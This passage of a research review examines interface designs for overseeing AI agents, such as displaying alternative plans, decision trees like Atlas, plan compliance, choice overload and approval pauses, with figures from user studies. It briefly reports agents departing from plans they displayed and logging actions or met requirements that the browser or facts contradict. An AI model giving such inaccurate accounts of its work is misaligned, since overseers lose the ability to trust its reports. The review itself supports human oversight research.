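| | Weekday | Weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | $800 | $900 |
| Non-residents | $1,100 | $1,200 |

Residency changes the total by $300 and the day changes it by $100, so the display should draw more attention to residency. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues call this kind of explanation decision sensitivity. Showing the average of the four totals, $1,000, would be less helpful because no group would pay that price.

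If only some of the children live in the state, none of the four totals is right. The display could still prevent the mistake, because the teacher would see that residency affects the price and could ask for a mixed price. Alternatives can therefore be useful even when none of them is correct for the user.

A grid becomes impractical as the number of decisions grows. With ten yes-or-no decisions, the display could instead show the agent's own path and the ten paths that each change one decision. Like the earlier suggestion of showing how single observations change the construction robot's plan, this can miss effects that depend on two changes together. For example, if a discount applies only to residents who come on a weekday, changing one decision at a time from the non-resident weekend price won't reveal it.

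The design space catalogues what designers have tried, mostly in other fields such as creative writing and data analysis. It doesn't establish which design choices work best for agents, and its creators have so far tested only quantity. It has no dimension for whether the agent carried out a displayed path, so a designer could follow the whole scheme and still present an invented path in the same way as a completed run.

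### Atlas

In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of showing users an agent's rejected options. They first interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who use agents for long research tasks. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000.

Atlas displays a completed run as a tree. The user's research goal is at the root and each node is one turn by the agent. Branches mark the directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out. Clicking a node shows what the agent did, what it produced and how the step was supposed to serve the goal. Users can also view the agent's papers, hypotheses and experiments in six other layouts, including a table and a timeline.

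Fourteen researchers each submitted two research questions. For each question, the agent worked alone for about 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items, most of them papers it had found. The participants reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in a standard workspace with a chat panel and a document viewer, spending about 20 minutes on each. They worked through six tasks, including tracing the run from beginning to end, finding a decision they would have made differently and choosing a next step for the research.

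Afterwards, the participants rated how well they could tell what the agent had chosen, why, and what it had considered but not pursued. Suh and colleagues call the combination of these three questions decision transparency. Its median rating was 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 with the standard workspace (p = 0.0002). Thirteen of the 14 participants also reported a lower workload with Atlas, but three found it easier to stay oriented in the standard workspace.

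The standard workspace's log contained the same deferred and rejected directions, but participants had to find them in a long text. The comparison therefore suggests that layout strongly affects how visible the alternatives feel. Eight participants used the abandoned directions as ideas for what to do next.

The study had no objective measure of whether participants correctly identified the agent's decisions or judged them well, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish any improvement in verification or research quality. To test understanding, they could have asked participants to name the directions the agent had dropped and compared the answers with the log. Runs also averaged 190 items in the standard workspace and 151 in Atlas, so participants had somewhat less to review with Atlas.

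The alternatives also call for some caution, because the size of the tree mostly reflects the prompt's instructions. Each research cycle had five phases, and in two of them the prompt required the agent to write two or three "Deferred" options. An average run had 15.9 turns, of which about 6.4 would belong to those phases. The instruction alone would therefore produce about 13 to 19 deferred options per run, compared with the 22.2 that the researchers counted. Some of these may still have been serious candidates.

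The study's instructions created further branches by requiring the agent to write four hypotheses per cycle and test two. One participant liked that Atlas showed which hypotheses the agent had not tested. This was useful information, but the instructions had determined how many the agent left out. A display could make this clear by labelling such options "requested by the system".

### Missed errors in detailed logs

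*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* measured whether people found errors, in three studies of 12 people each. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI themselves and could intervene while it worked. The interface listed every step and action, with summaries and screenshots. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe searches and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

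Many of the errors were small and easy to overlook. In six of the aquarium calculations, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. The display often included the information, but participants found the log long and repetitive. Some checked beyond the final answer only if it looked suspicious.

The second study tested three shorter summaries of completed runs. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A "citation" summary explained the answer in text with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with citations and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

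The participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes it easy to see that an agent visited the right website and searched for the right thing, but it hides errors within a step. It also shows only the path the agent took, and several participants wanted to see what else it could have done.

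In the third study, the researchers added a specification to the full log and linked each requirement and assumption to the supporting evidence. Every participant judged four results with this interface and four with the original log. Half of the results were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the original log.

That small gain came only from the correct answers, of which participants accepted all 24 with the new interface and 22 with the old one. The published averages fit only one set of group sizes, which implies that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. When they recognised a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. But when they accepted one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one.

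The design may have encouraged this false confidence. The specification displayed a green tick whenever the agent logged a requirement as met, even if it had not been met. It also stated the agent's assumptions but did not show what would have happened under different ones.

These results make the ratings in the Atlas study harder to interpret. Participants felt more confident about what to do next when using Atlas, but the study can't show whether that confidence was justified. A tree with many rejected branches may help people question the agent's decisions, or it may make the agent look thorough. Researchers could test this by inserting known errors into a run and counting how many people find them with and without the tree.

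### Whether agents follow the plans they display

Unlike the construction robot, which is bound to the branches of its tree, a language-model agent can depart from the plan it wrote. Oota and colleagues found that agents did so most often when plans were long. On ALFWorld, agents kept to the declared order in 37% to 50% of runs when the plan had four or five steps, depending on the model, in 5% to 21% when it had six or seven, and in about 1% at most when it had eight to ten. Alternative plans displayed upfront would therefore be least reliable for tasks with many steps, where users probably most want a forecast.

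These percentages are rough. Oota and colleagues had two people check 100 of the runs by hand, and their judgments agreed only modestly with the automatic check (κ = 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The two people agreed with each other about as little (κ = 0.35), which suggests that it's often unclear what counts as following a plan. The paper's text and its table also give different figures for WebArena, the benchmark on which agents appeared to follow their plans most often.

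A designer can make a plan more dependable by having a program give the agent one step at a time in the declared order. The displayed plan then accurately shows the order in which the agent will attempt the steps, but the agent may not finish them. On ALFWorld, agents that had to follow a fixed plan completed all of its steps in only 54% to 73% of tasks before reaching their action limit.

A fixed plan is also a disadvantage when something unexpected happens. The agents with fixed plans succeeded in 52% to 56% of tasks, compared with 55% to 66% for agents that revised the remaining steps as they went. A designer may have to accept a less predictable agent to get a more successful one. It would then make sense to show only the next few steps and update the display whenever the agent revises its plan.

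Liu and colleagues studied how well agents follow plans that someone else has written. The standard plan for fixing a software bug had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, write a patch and validate it. Liu and colleagues measured compliance as

PC = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur at all. Order is the share whose first occurrences are in the right sequence. Fidelity falls below 1 if the agent adds phases that are not in the plan. Suppose the plan is to find the code, reproduce the bug, write a patch and validate it, but the agent reproduces the bug before looking for the code. Coverage is 1, but only three of the four phases are in the right relative order, so order is 0.75. With no added phases, fidelity is 1 and PC is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.91. This may look high for an agent that swapped its first two phases,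 so designers should not read PC as the probability that a displayed plan is accurate.

In 21,120 runs with four models, three often skipped the planned phase of reproducing the bug. The fourth, Devstral-small, usually completed all four planned phases in order but added others. Average compliance with the plan was 13% lower on a harder set of problems. Repeating the plan every five steps improved compliance for one model and left it about the same for the others, though all four fixed somewhat more bugs.

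The experiments also show that an agent can match a plan without being guided by it. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, Devstral-small still followed most of the same workflow, probably because it had learned that workflow in training. When they gave it a plan without the reproduction phase, it often reproduced the bug anyway. The agent using DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan less closely than the others, yet its success rate dropped substantially without the plan, so the plan evidently affected its work despite predicting its actions poorly.

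The same caution applies to the reasons an agent gives. A user can, in principle, check a claimed action against the outside world. One participant in the Magentic-UI studies read in the log that the agent had added three items to a restaurant order, but the cart in the browser showed only two. A stated reason is harder to check because the user can't see what caused the agent's choice.

Researchers can test whether an agent's stated reason drove its decision by changing the circumstances the reason refers to. Suppose the tree in Atlas lists a shortage of papers as the agent's reason for abandoning a direction. Researchers could supply more papers and rerun that step several times. If the agent still abandoned the direction just as often, the shortage probably did not drive the decision. Neither the Atlas study nor the plan-compliance studies tested stated reasons this way. Until someone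 does, a display can truthfully present stated reasons only as the agent's own account.

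## How many alternatives to show, and their effect on reliance and effort

The 2026 Agentic Path Maps study also includes the most direct test of how many alternatives to show. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed people one, three or nine of the agent's possible results, always after the agent had finished. The 2023 experiment compared showing ten traces at once with showing two at a time, but the two groups also saw them at different moments.

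### The experiment

The 48 participants, most recruited through a university, knew some statistics but were not expert analysts. Each considered whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a fight. For each question, the study used the nine expert-specified analyses mentioned earlier, which were all defensible but gave conflicting directions for the effect. The analyses differed partly in their covariates, the other variables an analyst controls for.

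For one question, each participant saw a single result, which was always the lowest or the highest of the nine. For the other question, half of the participants saw all nine results, and half saw only the lowest, the median and the highest.

Participants recorded their beliefs before and after seeing the results. They placed a yellow line at the relationship they thought most likely, then used a slider to spread grey lines over the plausible alternatives around it. They could study the results as long as they liked, though the researchers encouraged them to move on after ten minutes. They could not see the results when they recorded their second belief.

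The several results appeared in a decision matrix. This invented example has three analyses:

| | Analysis 1 | Analysis 2 | Analysis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Result** | −3 | 2 | 5 |
| Covariate: gender | ■ | ■ | |
| Covariate: age | | ■ | ■ |
| Model: linear | ■ | ■ | |
| Model: Poisson | | | ■ |

The columns are analyses, ordered from the smallest result to the largest. Each row is an option, and a box means the analysis used it. A reader can see that adding age to the first analysis raises the result from −3 to 2. The third analysis drops gender and changes the model, so she can't tell which change raised the result to 5. In the real display, users could click a box or a row for an explanation, and the code for the selected analysis appeared below the matrix.

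The single result had a simpler layout, with a button for each decision, so the comparison between one result and several also involves a change of layout. The layout was the same for three and nine results.

### Weight of advice

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured overreliance by the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the advice that a person's belief moves:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (displayed − initial).

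Suppose a participant first estimates the effect at 1, sees a single result of 5, and changes her estimate to 4. Her weight of advice is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. It would be 0 if she had ignored the result and 1 if she had adopted it.

When a participant saw several results, the researchers used the one she had moved towards as the displayed value in the formula, presumably the extreme on that side. Suppose another participant also starts at 1, sees the three results in the table and ends at 2. She moved upwards, so the displayed value is 5 and her weight of advice is (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25.

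The second participant has a low weight of advice even though she fully accepted the median result. Anyone who considers all the results will tend to give an extreme one less weight than someone who has seen only that result. The first participant was not careless, because she could not have known that an equally defensible analysis gave −3. In this experiment, a high weight of advice mostly shows how far an unrepresentative result misled someone. That is a different failure from accepting a result that she could have recognised as wrong.

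The formula can also give extreme weights when the initial belief is close to the displayed result. Someone who starts at 4.9, sees a 5 and ends at 4 has a weight of −9. The preregistered analysis did not cover such outliers, so the researchers departed from it by removing all weights below −0.5 or above 1.5.

### Effects on beliefs

The table compares several results (three or nine) with one. The standardised effects appear to be in standard deviations.

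| Measure | Standardised effect | Interval | Difference in original units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice on an extreme result | −0.63 | −0.99 to −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Distance of final belief from the median result | −0.38 | −0.76 to 0.00 | −0.95 (z-score) |
| Width of the belief interval | 0.09 | −0.23 to 0.39 | 2% of the slider's range |
| Time spent reviewing | 0.96 | 0.68 to 1.25 | 138 seconds |
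| Intrinsic load | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 0.67 points |
| Extraneous load | 0.31 | −0.06 to 0.67 | 0.41 points |
| Germane load | 0.17 | −0.17 to 0.50 | 0.18 points |

People who saw several results put much less weight on the extremes and ended closer to the median. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call the first effect (0.63 standard deviations) very large and the second (0.38) large, but the thresholds they cite were designed for correlations. Converted to correlations, the effects are about 0.30, which those thresholds class as large, and about 0.19, just short of medium.

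The single result was deliberately extreme, so the experiment shows how badly one result can mislead people, not how badly it usually does. An agent that picked one of the nine analyses at random would get the lowest or highest result only 22% of the time.

The median isn't a correct answer either, because it depends on which analyses the experts included and counts them equally. If five of the nine had shared a questionable covariate, the median would probably have reflected that choice. This problem could be worse when an agent generates the alternatives, since some of them may be indefensible.

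Participants' stated uncertainty barely changed when they saw defensible analyses that disagreed even about the direction of an effect. Their belief intervals were wider by only about 2% of the slider's range, and the data are also compatible with no change. Seven participants said they had dealt with the conflicting results by widening their uncertainty, five said they had relied on the median, and four had looked for the one correct analysis. Someone who treats the median as the answer can end up with a more moderate belief and be just as sure of it. Designers therefore shouldn't assume that showing conflicting results will make users cautious.

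Participants rarely thought of other analyses by themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six named a specific alternative, four of them a covariate and two a model. Another ten wanted to change the covariates or the model but did not say how. One said that suitable methods didn't come to mind because their statistics were "kind of rusty". Asking users to question an agent's choices may therefore achieve little unless the display also shows them alternatives to compare.

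The effect of a single result may also depend on whether it agrees with the person's initial belief. Among people who saw one result, those whose belief it contradicted gave it less weight (−0.22) and reported less productive thinking about it (−0.33), though the intervals for both differences include zero. If these differences are real, people discount a result that contradicts their belief without examining it closely, so showing a user one alternative that contradicts hers may not be enough to make her think.

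The experiment involved judging finished work, so there was no next action to predict. It therefore can't show whether three or nine alternatives would help someone anticipate what an agent will do.

### Time and mental effort

Participants spent about 138 seconds longer with several results than with one. They also completed a questionnaire on three kinds of cognitive load, the mental effort a task requires. The score for each kind was the average of five answers, on a scale from 1 to 9.

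- Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material. Nine analyses with different covariates are harder to understand than one, however well the designer presents them.
- Extraneous load comes from the presentation, for example from having to trace a box back to the label of its row.
- Germane load is the effort that goes into learning, such as working out why controlling for age would change the result. Psychologists are still refining this concept.

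Designers usually want to reduce extraneous load and may want to increase germane load. Showing several results raised both, as well as intrinsic load, but the evidence is clear only for intrinsic load. The intervals for the other two include zero, and the change of layout may account for some of the extraneous load.

Two-thirds of the participants preferred the display with several results despite the extra effort. One said it felt like doing more of the work instead of simply trusting that the AI's approach was the only possible one. Five asked for a simpler initial overview with details on request, and others wanted filters or clearer highlighting of the differences. Two wanted to know which analysis the agent preferred. Showing that preference might save effort, but it could also bring back the reliance on one result that showing the other eight had reduced.

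### Nine results against three

The researchers also compared the 24 people who saw nine results with the 24 who saw three.

| Measure | Effect of nine compared with three | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice on an extreme result | −0.20 | −0.74 to 0.34 |
| Distance of final belief from the median result | −0.24 | −0.80 to 0.34 |
| Width of the belief interval | 0.03 | −0.40 to 0.44 |
| Time spent reviewing | 0.18 | −0.42 to 0.74 |
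| Intrinsic load | 0.22 | −0.36 to 0.78 |
| Extraneous load | 0.08 | −0.47 to 0.68 |
| Germane load | −0.14 | −0.75 to 0.43 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that showing more alternatives has diminishing returns and that a sample of three may be a good compromise. The estimates fit this conclusion. In original units, showing three or nine results instead of one reduced the weight of advice by 0.28 on average, and showing nine reduced it by 0.08 more than showing three. If the three-result and nine-result groups are weighted equally, the reductions were about 0.24 and 0.32. The first two extra results would then reduce the weight of advice by about 0.12 each, and the next six by only about 0.013 each.

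But every interval in the table includes zero. The extra reduction from nine results could be as large as 0.25, which would make the last six results together about as useful as the first two. It could also be negative, which would mean nine results work worse than three. With 24 people in each group, the experiment was too small to distinguish these possibilities.

People spent only about 26 seconds longer on the results of nine analyses than on those of three, or about four seconds per extra analysis. This estimate is also uncertain, but it suggests that most people looked at the overall pattern and did not study the additional analyses. If so, the number of columns matters less than how easily users can see the range and middle of the results.

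The group with three results also had an advantage, because it saw the lowest, the median and the highest. These three summarise the whole set well, but a designer must run all nine analyses to identify them, so showing only these three reduces the user's effort but not the computation. Three analyses picked at random would often miss both extremes. Medoids, the typical members of clusters that Porteous and colleagues display, might also miss both, even if silhouette scores had correctly indicated three clusters.

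### Two answers against three

Other studies have varied the number of answers people receive from AI systems. They mostly concern advice or information rather than an agent's possible courses of action, but they also tend to find that the benefits stop growing early.

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. When passages contradicted each other, readers rated the AI as less capable but scored better on questions about the content. The improvement was largest with two passages, possibly because readers had no majority to follow and had to compare them, whereas three passages always produce a majority. All the passages answered the same question, so this result may not generalize.

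In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 260 people made 50 predictions each, with advice from one, three or five AI advisers. The tasks were to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend and whether a person on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Every adviser was right in exactly 70% of cases.

In two of the tasks, three advisers improved accuracy compared with one, from 70.6% to 73.7% for income and from a median of 64% to 68% for dating. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task. This doesn't prove that five are worse than three, since the groups had only about 30 people each and the improvement with five in the dating task was close to significant (p = 0.064).

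In theory, five advisers should have been better than three. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 78%

for three advisers, and about 84% for five. But the advisers were decision trees trained on the same data, so they probably shared many of their errors. Samples from one language model have the same weakness, as the agent that consistently assumed its users lived out of state showed. A designer who wants more alternatives to be informative has to make them differ in their assumptions.

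### When alternatives agree

People rely heavily on agreement among advisers. In Tsuchiya and Baba's income task, some participants answered correctly, then saw at least two of three advisers give the wrong answer. If one adviser dissented, participants kept their own answer 60% of the time. If all three agreed, they kept it only 21% of the time. The other two tasks had similar gaps. Unanimous advice also made people more likely to correct their own mistakes, so following it was often sensible.

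Too much disagreement did not help either. In all three tasks, people's accuracy improved after they saw advice from five advisers who split four to one. It did not improve significantly in any task when the advisers split three to two.

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) compared showing participants one GPT-4 response to a question with showing them ten. They found no significant effects on trust or workload, but with only 19 participants they could have missed quite large ones. In interviews, some participants said they took similarity between responses as a sign of reliability.

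One of the study's questions shows the risk of trusting the most common answer. Clarissa and Keira each have a brother, but Clarissa is the youngest in her family and Keira is the oldest in hers. Asked who had an elder brother, GPT-4 began eight of the ten displayed responses by naming Keira, who can't have one because she is the oldest. A user who counted the answers would have trusted the wrong one, but could have found the mistake by comparing the reasoning in two conflicting responses. Current models would probably solve this puzzle easily, but the same thing can happen with any error that a model makes more often than not.

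Disagreement can also make people reject good advice. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Across two experiments with 944 participants, those who saw a second opinion next to every AI recommendation accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more correct ones. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly, and in the first experiment they took longer to decide. The results were similar whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI.

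In the Agentic Path Maps experiment, the single displayed result was always extreme, so giving it less weight always counted as an improvement. But if an agent's first result is usually good, an alternative that makes users doubt it will sometimes do harm. To find out how often, researchers would have to include cases where the first result suits the user and count how many people abandon it.

### Choice overload

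Research on choice overload, the idea that too many options make people worse off, long predates language models. In the best-known experiment, shoppers passed a tasting table with either six or 24 jams and received a discount coupon. Of those who saw six jams, 30% bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24.

Later experiments often did not find such an effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), where a positive number means that more options made things worse. Individual results varied considerably in both directions. Published experiments were more likely to report overload than unpublished ones.

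Critics objected that the average effect meant little if some conditions cause overload and others prevent it. In *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2011) excluded the conditions in which people had expertise, prior preferences or time pressure, and the average effect was still only 0.04. They also noted that people with established preferences benefit from more options, but that this doesn't mean people without them reliably suffer.

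The critics later published their own meta-analysis, *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015). It covered 99 observations from 7,202 people and found that overload was more likely when the options were complex, the decision was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or they mainly wanted to save effort. The overall effect was significant once the analysis accounted for these factors.

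Both sides agree that the effect of showing more options depends on circumstances, but they disagree about whether anyone can predict it. More options don't always cause overload. Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025), in *Let Me Think About It*, found that offering more charities increased donations and improved the donors' experience.

This research transfers poorly to displays of alternative plans. The small sets in the 2010 meta-analysis averaged seven options and the large ones 34, so even nine results would be close to a small set. The experiments also measured whether people chose something and how satisfied they were, not whether they understood it. If the alternatives are contingencies, the user has nothing to choose, and the main risk is that she forgets or confuses them.

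The 2015 factors are still a useful warning for agents that offer choices. Overload is more likely when people want to save effort, which is often why they delegate a task, and when they have not yet considered what they want, which is when alternatives matter most. The options may also be long and technical.

### Stakes and expertise

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect displays of alternatives to be most useful for high-stakes tasks that involve many criteria and depend on the user's circumstances. In the earlier example, a wrong assumption about residency would cost the teacher $300. If reviewing several alternatives takes her 138 extra seconds and her time is worth $30 an hour, the review costs about $1.15, so it is worthwhile if it prevents the mistake more than about once in 260 purchases. If the mistake cost only $3, the review would have to prevent it in more than a third of purchases.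 This rough calculation leaves out the cost of producing the alternatives, which the study did not measure and which could be much higher if the agent has to repeat a long task.

High stakes also justify showing more alternatives. One alternative that changes the most influential decision may be enough for a low-stakes task, but users may also need to see unlikely alternatives with severe results when the task is dangerous.

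People may also treat advice differently when the stakes are high. Tsuchiya and Baba reminded participants in the reoffending task that such judgements have serious consequences. These participants relied more on their own judgement than those in the income task, and extra advisers did not significantly improve their accuracy. The tasks differed in other ways, so the stakes may not explain these results, but designers shouldn't assume that alternatives will influence people most in high-stakes decisions.

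The evidence on expertise is mixed. In the 2010 meta-analysis, people with expertise or prior preferences benefited from more options, probably because they could quickly discard most of them. But *Choice overload*, an online reference entry, cites work by Hadar and Sood (2014) suggesting that sellers should offer more choice for products people feel they know little about, such as wine, and less for familiar ones, such as soft drinks. Both findings concern shopping. Experts reviewing an agent's analysis could probably handle more alternatives than the novices in the 2026 study, but they may also need fewer because they can think of some themselves.

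The right number of alternatives can also change while a person works. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024) found that some participants wanted to see fewer model responses after they had inspected many. Several hesitated to look at many at once because they expected to feel overwhelmed, but one often read hundreds when using a model for creative writing.

An interface could accommodate these differences by starting with a few contrasting alternatives and letting the user ask for more. Lu and colleagues tested a version of this in a third experiment, in which 336 people made the same kind of judgements and some could request a second opinion. Those who asked at least once accepted fewer wrong recommendations than comparable people without the option, and did not reject more correct ones. This held only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly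 often. When the analysis included people who never asked, those with the option again rejected more correct recommendations. A teacher who doesn't suspect that residency affects the price has no reason to request an alternative, so the initial alternatives should include the one that would reveal it.

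## Pausing so that the user can approve or choose a plan

An alternative plan is of little use if the user sees it too late to act on it. An interface can ask the user to approve a plan before the agent starts, stop the agent at decision points, or let the agent finish and then ask the user to review the result.

| Arrangement | What the user knows | What she can still change | Cost of waiting | If an action cannot be undone |
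|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before execution | The plan and the assumptions it states | Everything | One delay, before any work | She can prevent it if the plan mentions it |
| Pauses at decision points | Also what the agent has found so far | The remaining steps, and earlier ones if the agent redoes them | A delay at every pause | She can prevent it if the pause comes first |
| Review afterwards | The result and the log | Only what the agent can redo or reverse | None during the run, but the run may be wasted | She finds out too late |

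Before the aquarium search, the teacher could approve a plan to "find the price and buy the tickets", but neither she nor the agent would know yet that residency affects the price. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an earlier review for the same problem with permissions, which may not fit the situation in which the agent later uses them. If the agent paused just before payment, it would already have found the prices. In the 2023 experiment, the interleaved group saw its traces at pauses of this kind and best predicted what the robot would do, but nobody could approve or change anything.

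A pause can also show the user too little. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. For example, a request to email a spreadsheet looks harmless unless the user knows that the agent pasted salaries into it ten steps earlier.

### Approving and editing one plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested user involvement before and during execution with 248 people. An agent using GPT-3.5 wrote a numbered plan for each of six everyday tasks, then carried it out in a simulation. One group could edit the plans, another could approve or correct each action, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with the correct result.

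| Task | Original plan | No involvement | Planning only | Execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
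| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The averages are similar because involvement helped with some tasks and hurt with others. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one unless the user split the step. The alarm plan was already correct, and people who edited it tended to make it worse. Approving individual actions helped with the trip, where the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even then, fewer than a quarter of the runs succeeded. He and colleagues found a significant effect on the result in only these three tasks.

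Involvement did not help people judge when to trust the agent. He and colleagues counted trust in a plan as calibrated if the person trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one. In every group, trust was calibrated for an average of 50% or 51% of plans. Three of the six original plans were flawed, so someone who trusted all six would also have scored 50%. In the groups that could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% of people trusted each flawed plan. One participant mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine".

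The three tasks with flawed plans were also the three that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so the experiment can't show whether people check a plan more carefully when the stakes are high. Checking did take effort, since editing plans increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Editing also lowered people's confidence in the plans.

Even with a flawless plan, 235 of 717 runs went wrong, mostly because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a user who approves a plan still hasn't checked how the agent will carry it out.

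*SHRIMP* compared three versions of an interface for a two-armed robot that did kitchen tasks, such as setting a table. One version hid the plan, one showed its main steps, and the full version showed every step and let users edit them. All 35 participants used all three versions, and each version let them watch a simulation before the real robot moved.

People rated transparency 4.34 on average with the plan hidden and 4.77 with the full version (p = 0.026). They also felt more in control with the full version (p = 0.007), but they found it more demanding than the version with only the main steps (p = 0.002) and did not complete the tasks significantly better. The researchers conclude that seeing the main steps is not enough and that people also need to interact with the plan. However, transparency ratings for the main-steps version did not differ significantly from those for either other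 version, so it may have had a smaller benefit that the study missed. The full version also showed more detail, which could have raised the transparency ratings even without any editing by users.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) is a document editor for researchers that lets users alternate between planning and execution. Its agent proposes a few plans for answering a question, and the user picks one, edits it and assigns each step to the agent or to herself. The agent can pause after every step or continue until it reaches a step assigned to her, so she can decide in advance where it pauses.

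Sixteen researchers compared Cocoa with a chat interface to the same agent. They found Cocoa easier to steer (median 4 out of 5, against 3; p = 0.005), but neither significantly more useful nor significantly harder to use. They spent 34% of the session reading the agent's output with Cocoa and 54% with chat. Some ran one step at a time so that an early mistake would not spoil the later steps. Others let the agent continue while they read, since they could go back.

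In the lab, most participants gave every step to the agent. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, especially strategic decisions and close reading. Short experiments may therefore underestimate how much control people want over work they care about.

Of these three systems, only Cocoa offered a choice of plans. It was compared with a chat interface that had no editable plan, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of offering a choice. All three studies mostly tested previewing and editing one plan, so they provide little evidence about showing alternatives.

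### Whether users pick the better plan

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can tell which of two plans will help them more. Language models wrote two plans for each of 300 maths and trivia questions. The 126 participants compared the plans for a question, then received one of the two at random and followed it themselves, using a calculator or a web search. In total, they compared plans 5,584 times and tried to follow one 4,388 times.

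The researchers scored each plan by how accurately and quickly people solved the question with it, adjusting for each person's skill. With ties counted as half, the plan most people preferred was more helpful for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Each plan had only about seven attempts, so the scores are noisy, and even a perfect judge would have fallen well short of 100%. But the random assignment allows a second check that doesn't depend on the scores for individual plans. People who received the plan they preferred were generally no faster or more accurate than people who received the other one.

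Participants tended to prefer shorter plans. One question asked for the country of origin of the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a cricket team. Most people preferred a plan that used a single search, but the search led one of them to an irrelevant page. The other plan used two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it succeeded. Flaws like the one in the shorter plan are hard to spot before someone carries out the plan.

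An agent normally carries out its own plans, so Balepur and colleagues' test with a GPT-4o agent may be more relevant here. Users preferred the plan that worked better for the agent on 55% of the maths questions and 49% of the trivia questions. They were therefore about as bad at predicting which plans would help the agent as they were at predicting which would help themselves.

Users can still choose well when they know what each plan leads to. In Sukkerd and colleagues' delivery-robot experiment, people had to decide whether a route suited them, and seeing the alternatives' outcomes helped. Balepur and colleagues' participants, however, had to guess which plan would work. A designer can reasonably ask the teacher to choose between a weekday and a weekend visit, but it makes less sense to ask her which of two search strategies will find the right price.

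Letting users request a revision may also make them less critical. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. The plans came from a classical planner, which was always right, and GPT-4o, which was right half the time. After participants learned whether the plans were right, their trust averaged 6.3 out of 7 for the classical planner and 3.9 for GPT-4o.

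In another condition, participants could pick a line and have GPT-4o rewrite its plan from there. Their trust afterwards was higher than with plain GPT-4o (4.5), but they judged fewer plans correctly (69% versus 76%). Neither difference was statistically significant. If the differences are real, people may assume that a revised plan has been fixed, even though the same model wrote both versions.

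Explanations raised the share of correct judgements to 88% (p = 0.020) without raising trust. However, the researchers wrote these explanations and stated in them whether the plan was correct. An agent that could reliably identify wrong plans would not need to show them to its user.

### When a pause saves time

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise existing agents. When a result was wrong, people usually searched the log from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while the agent redid everything from that point. Pausing partway through leaves the user less to search and the agent less to redo, but the pause also takes time.

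For a single pause halfway through a task, this tradeoff can be simplified to

q₁R + (1 − q₁)q₂D > c,

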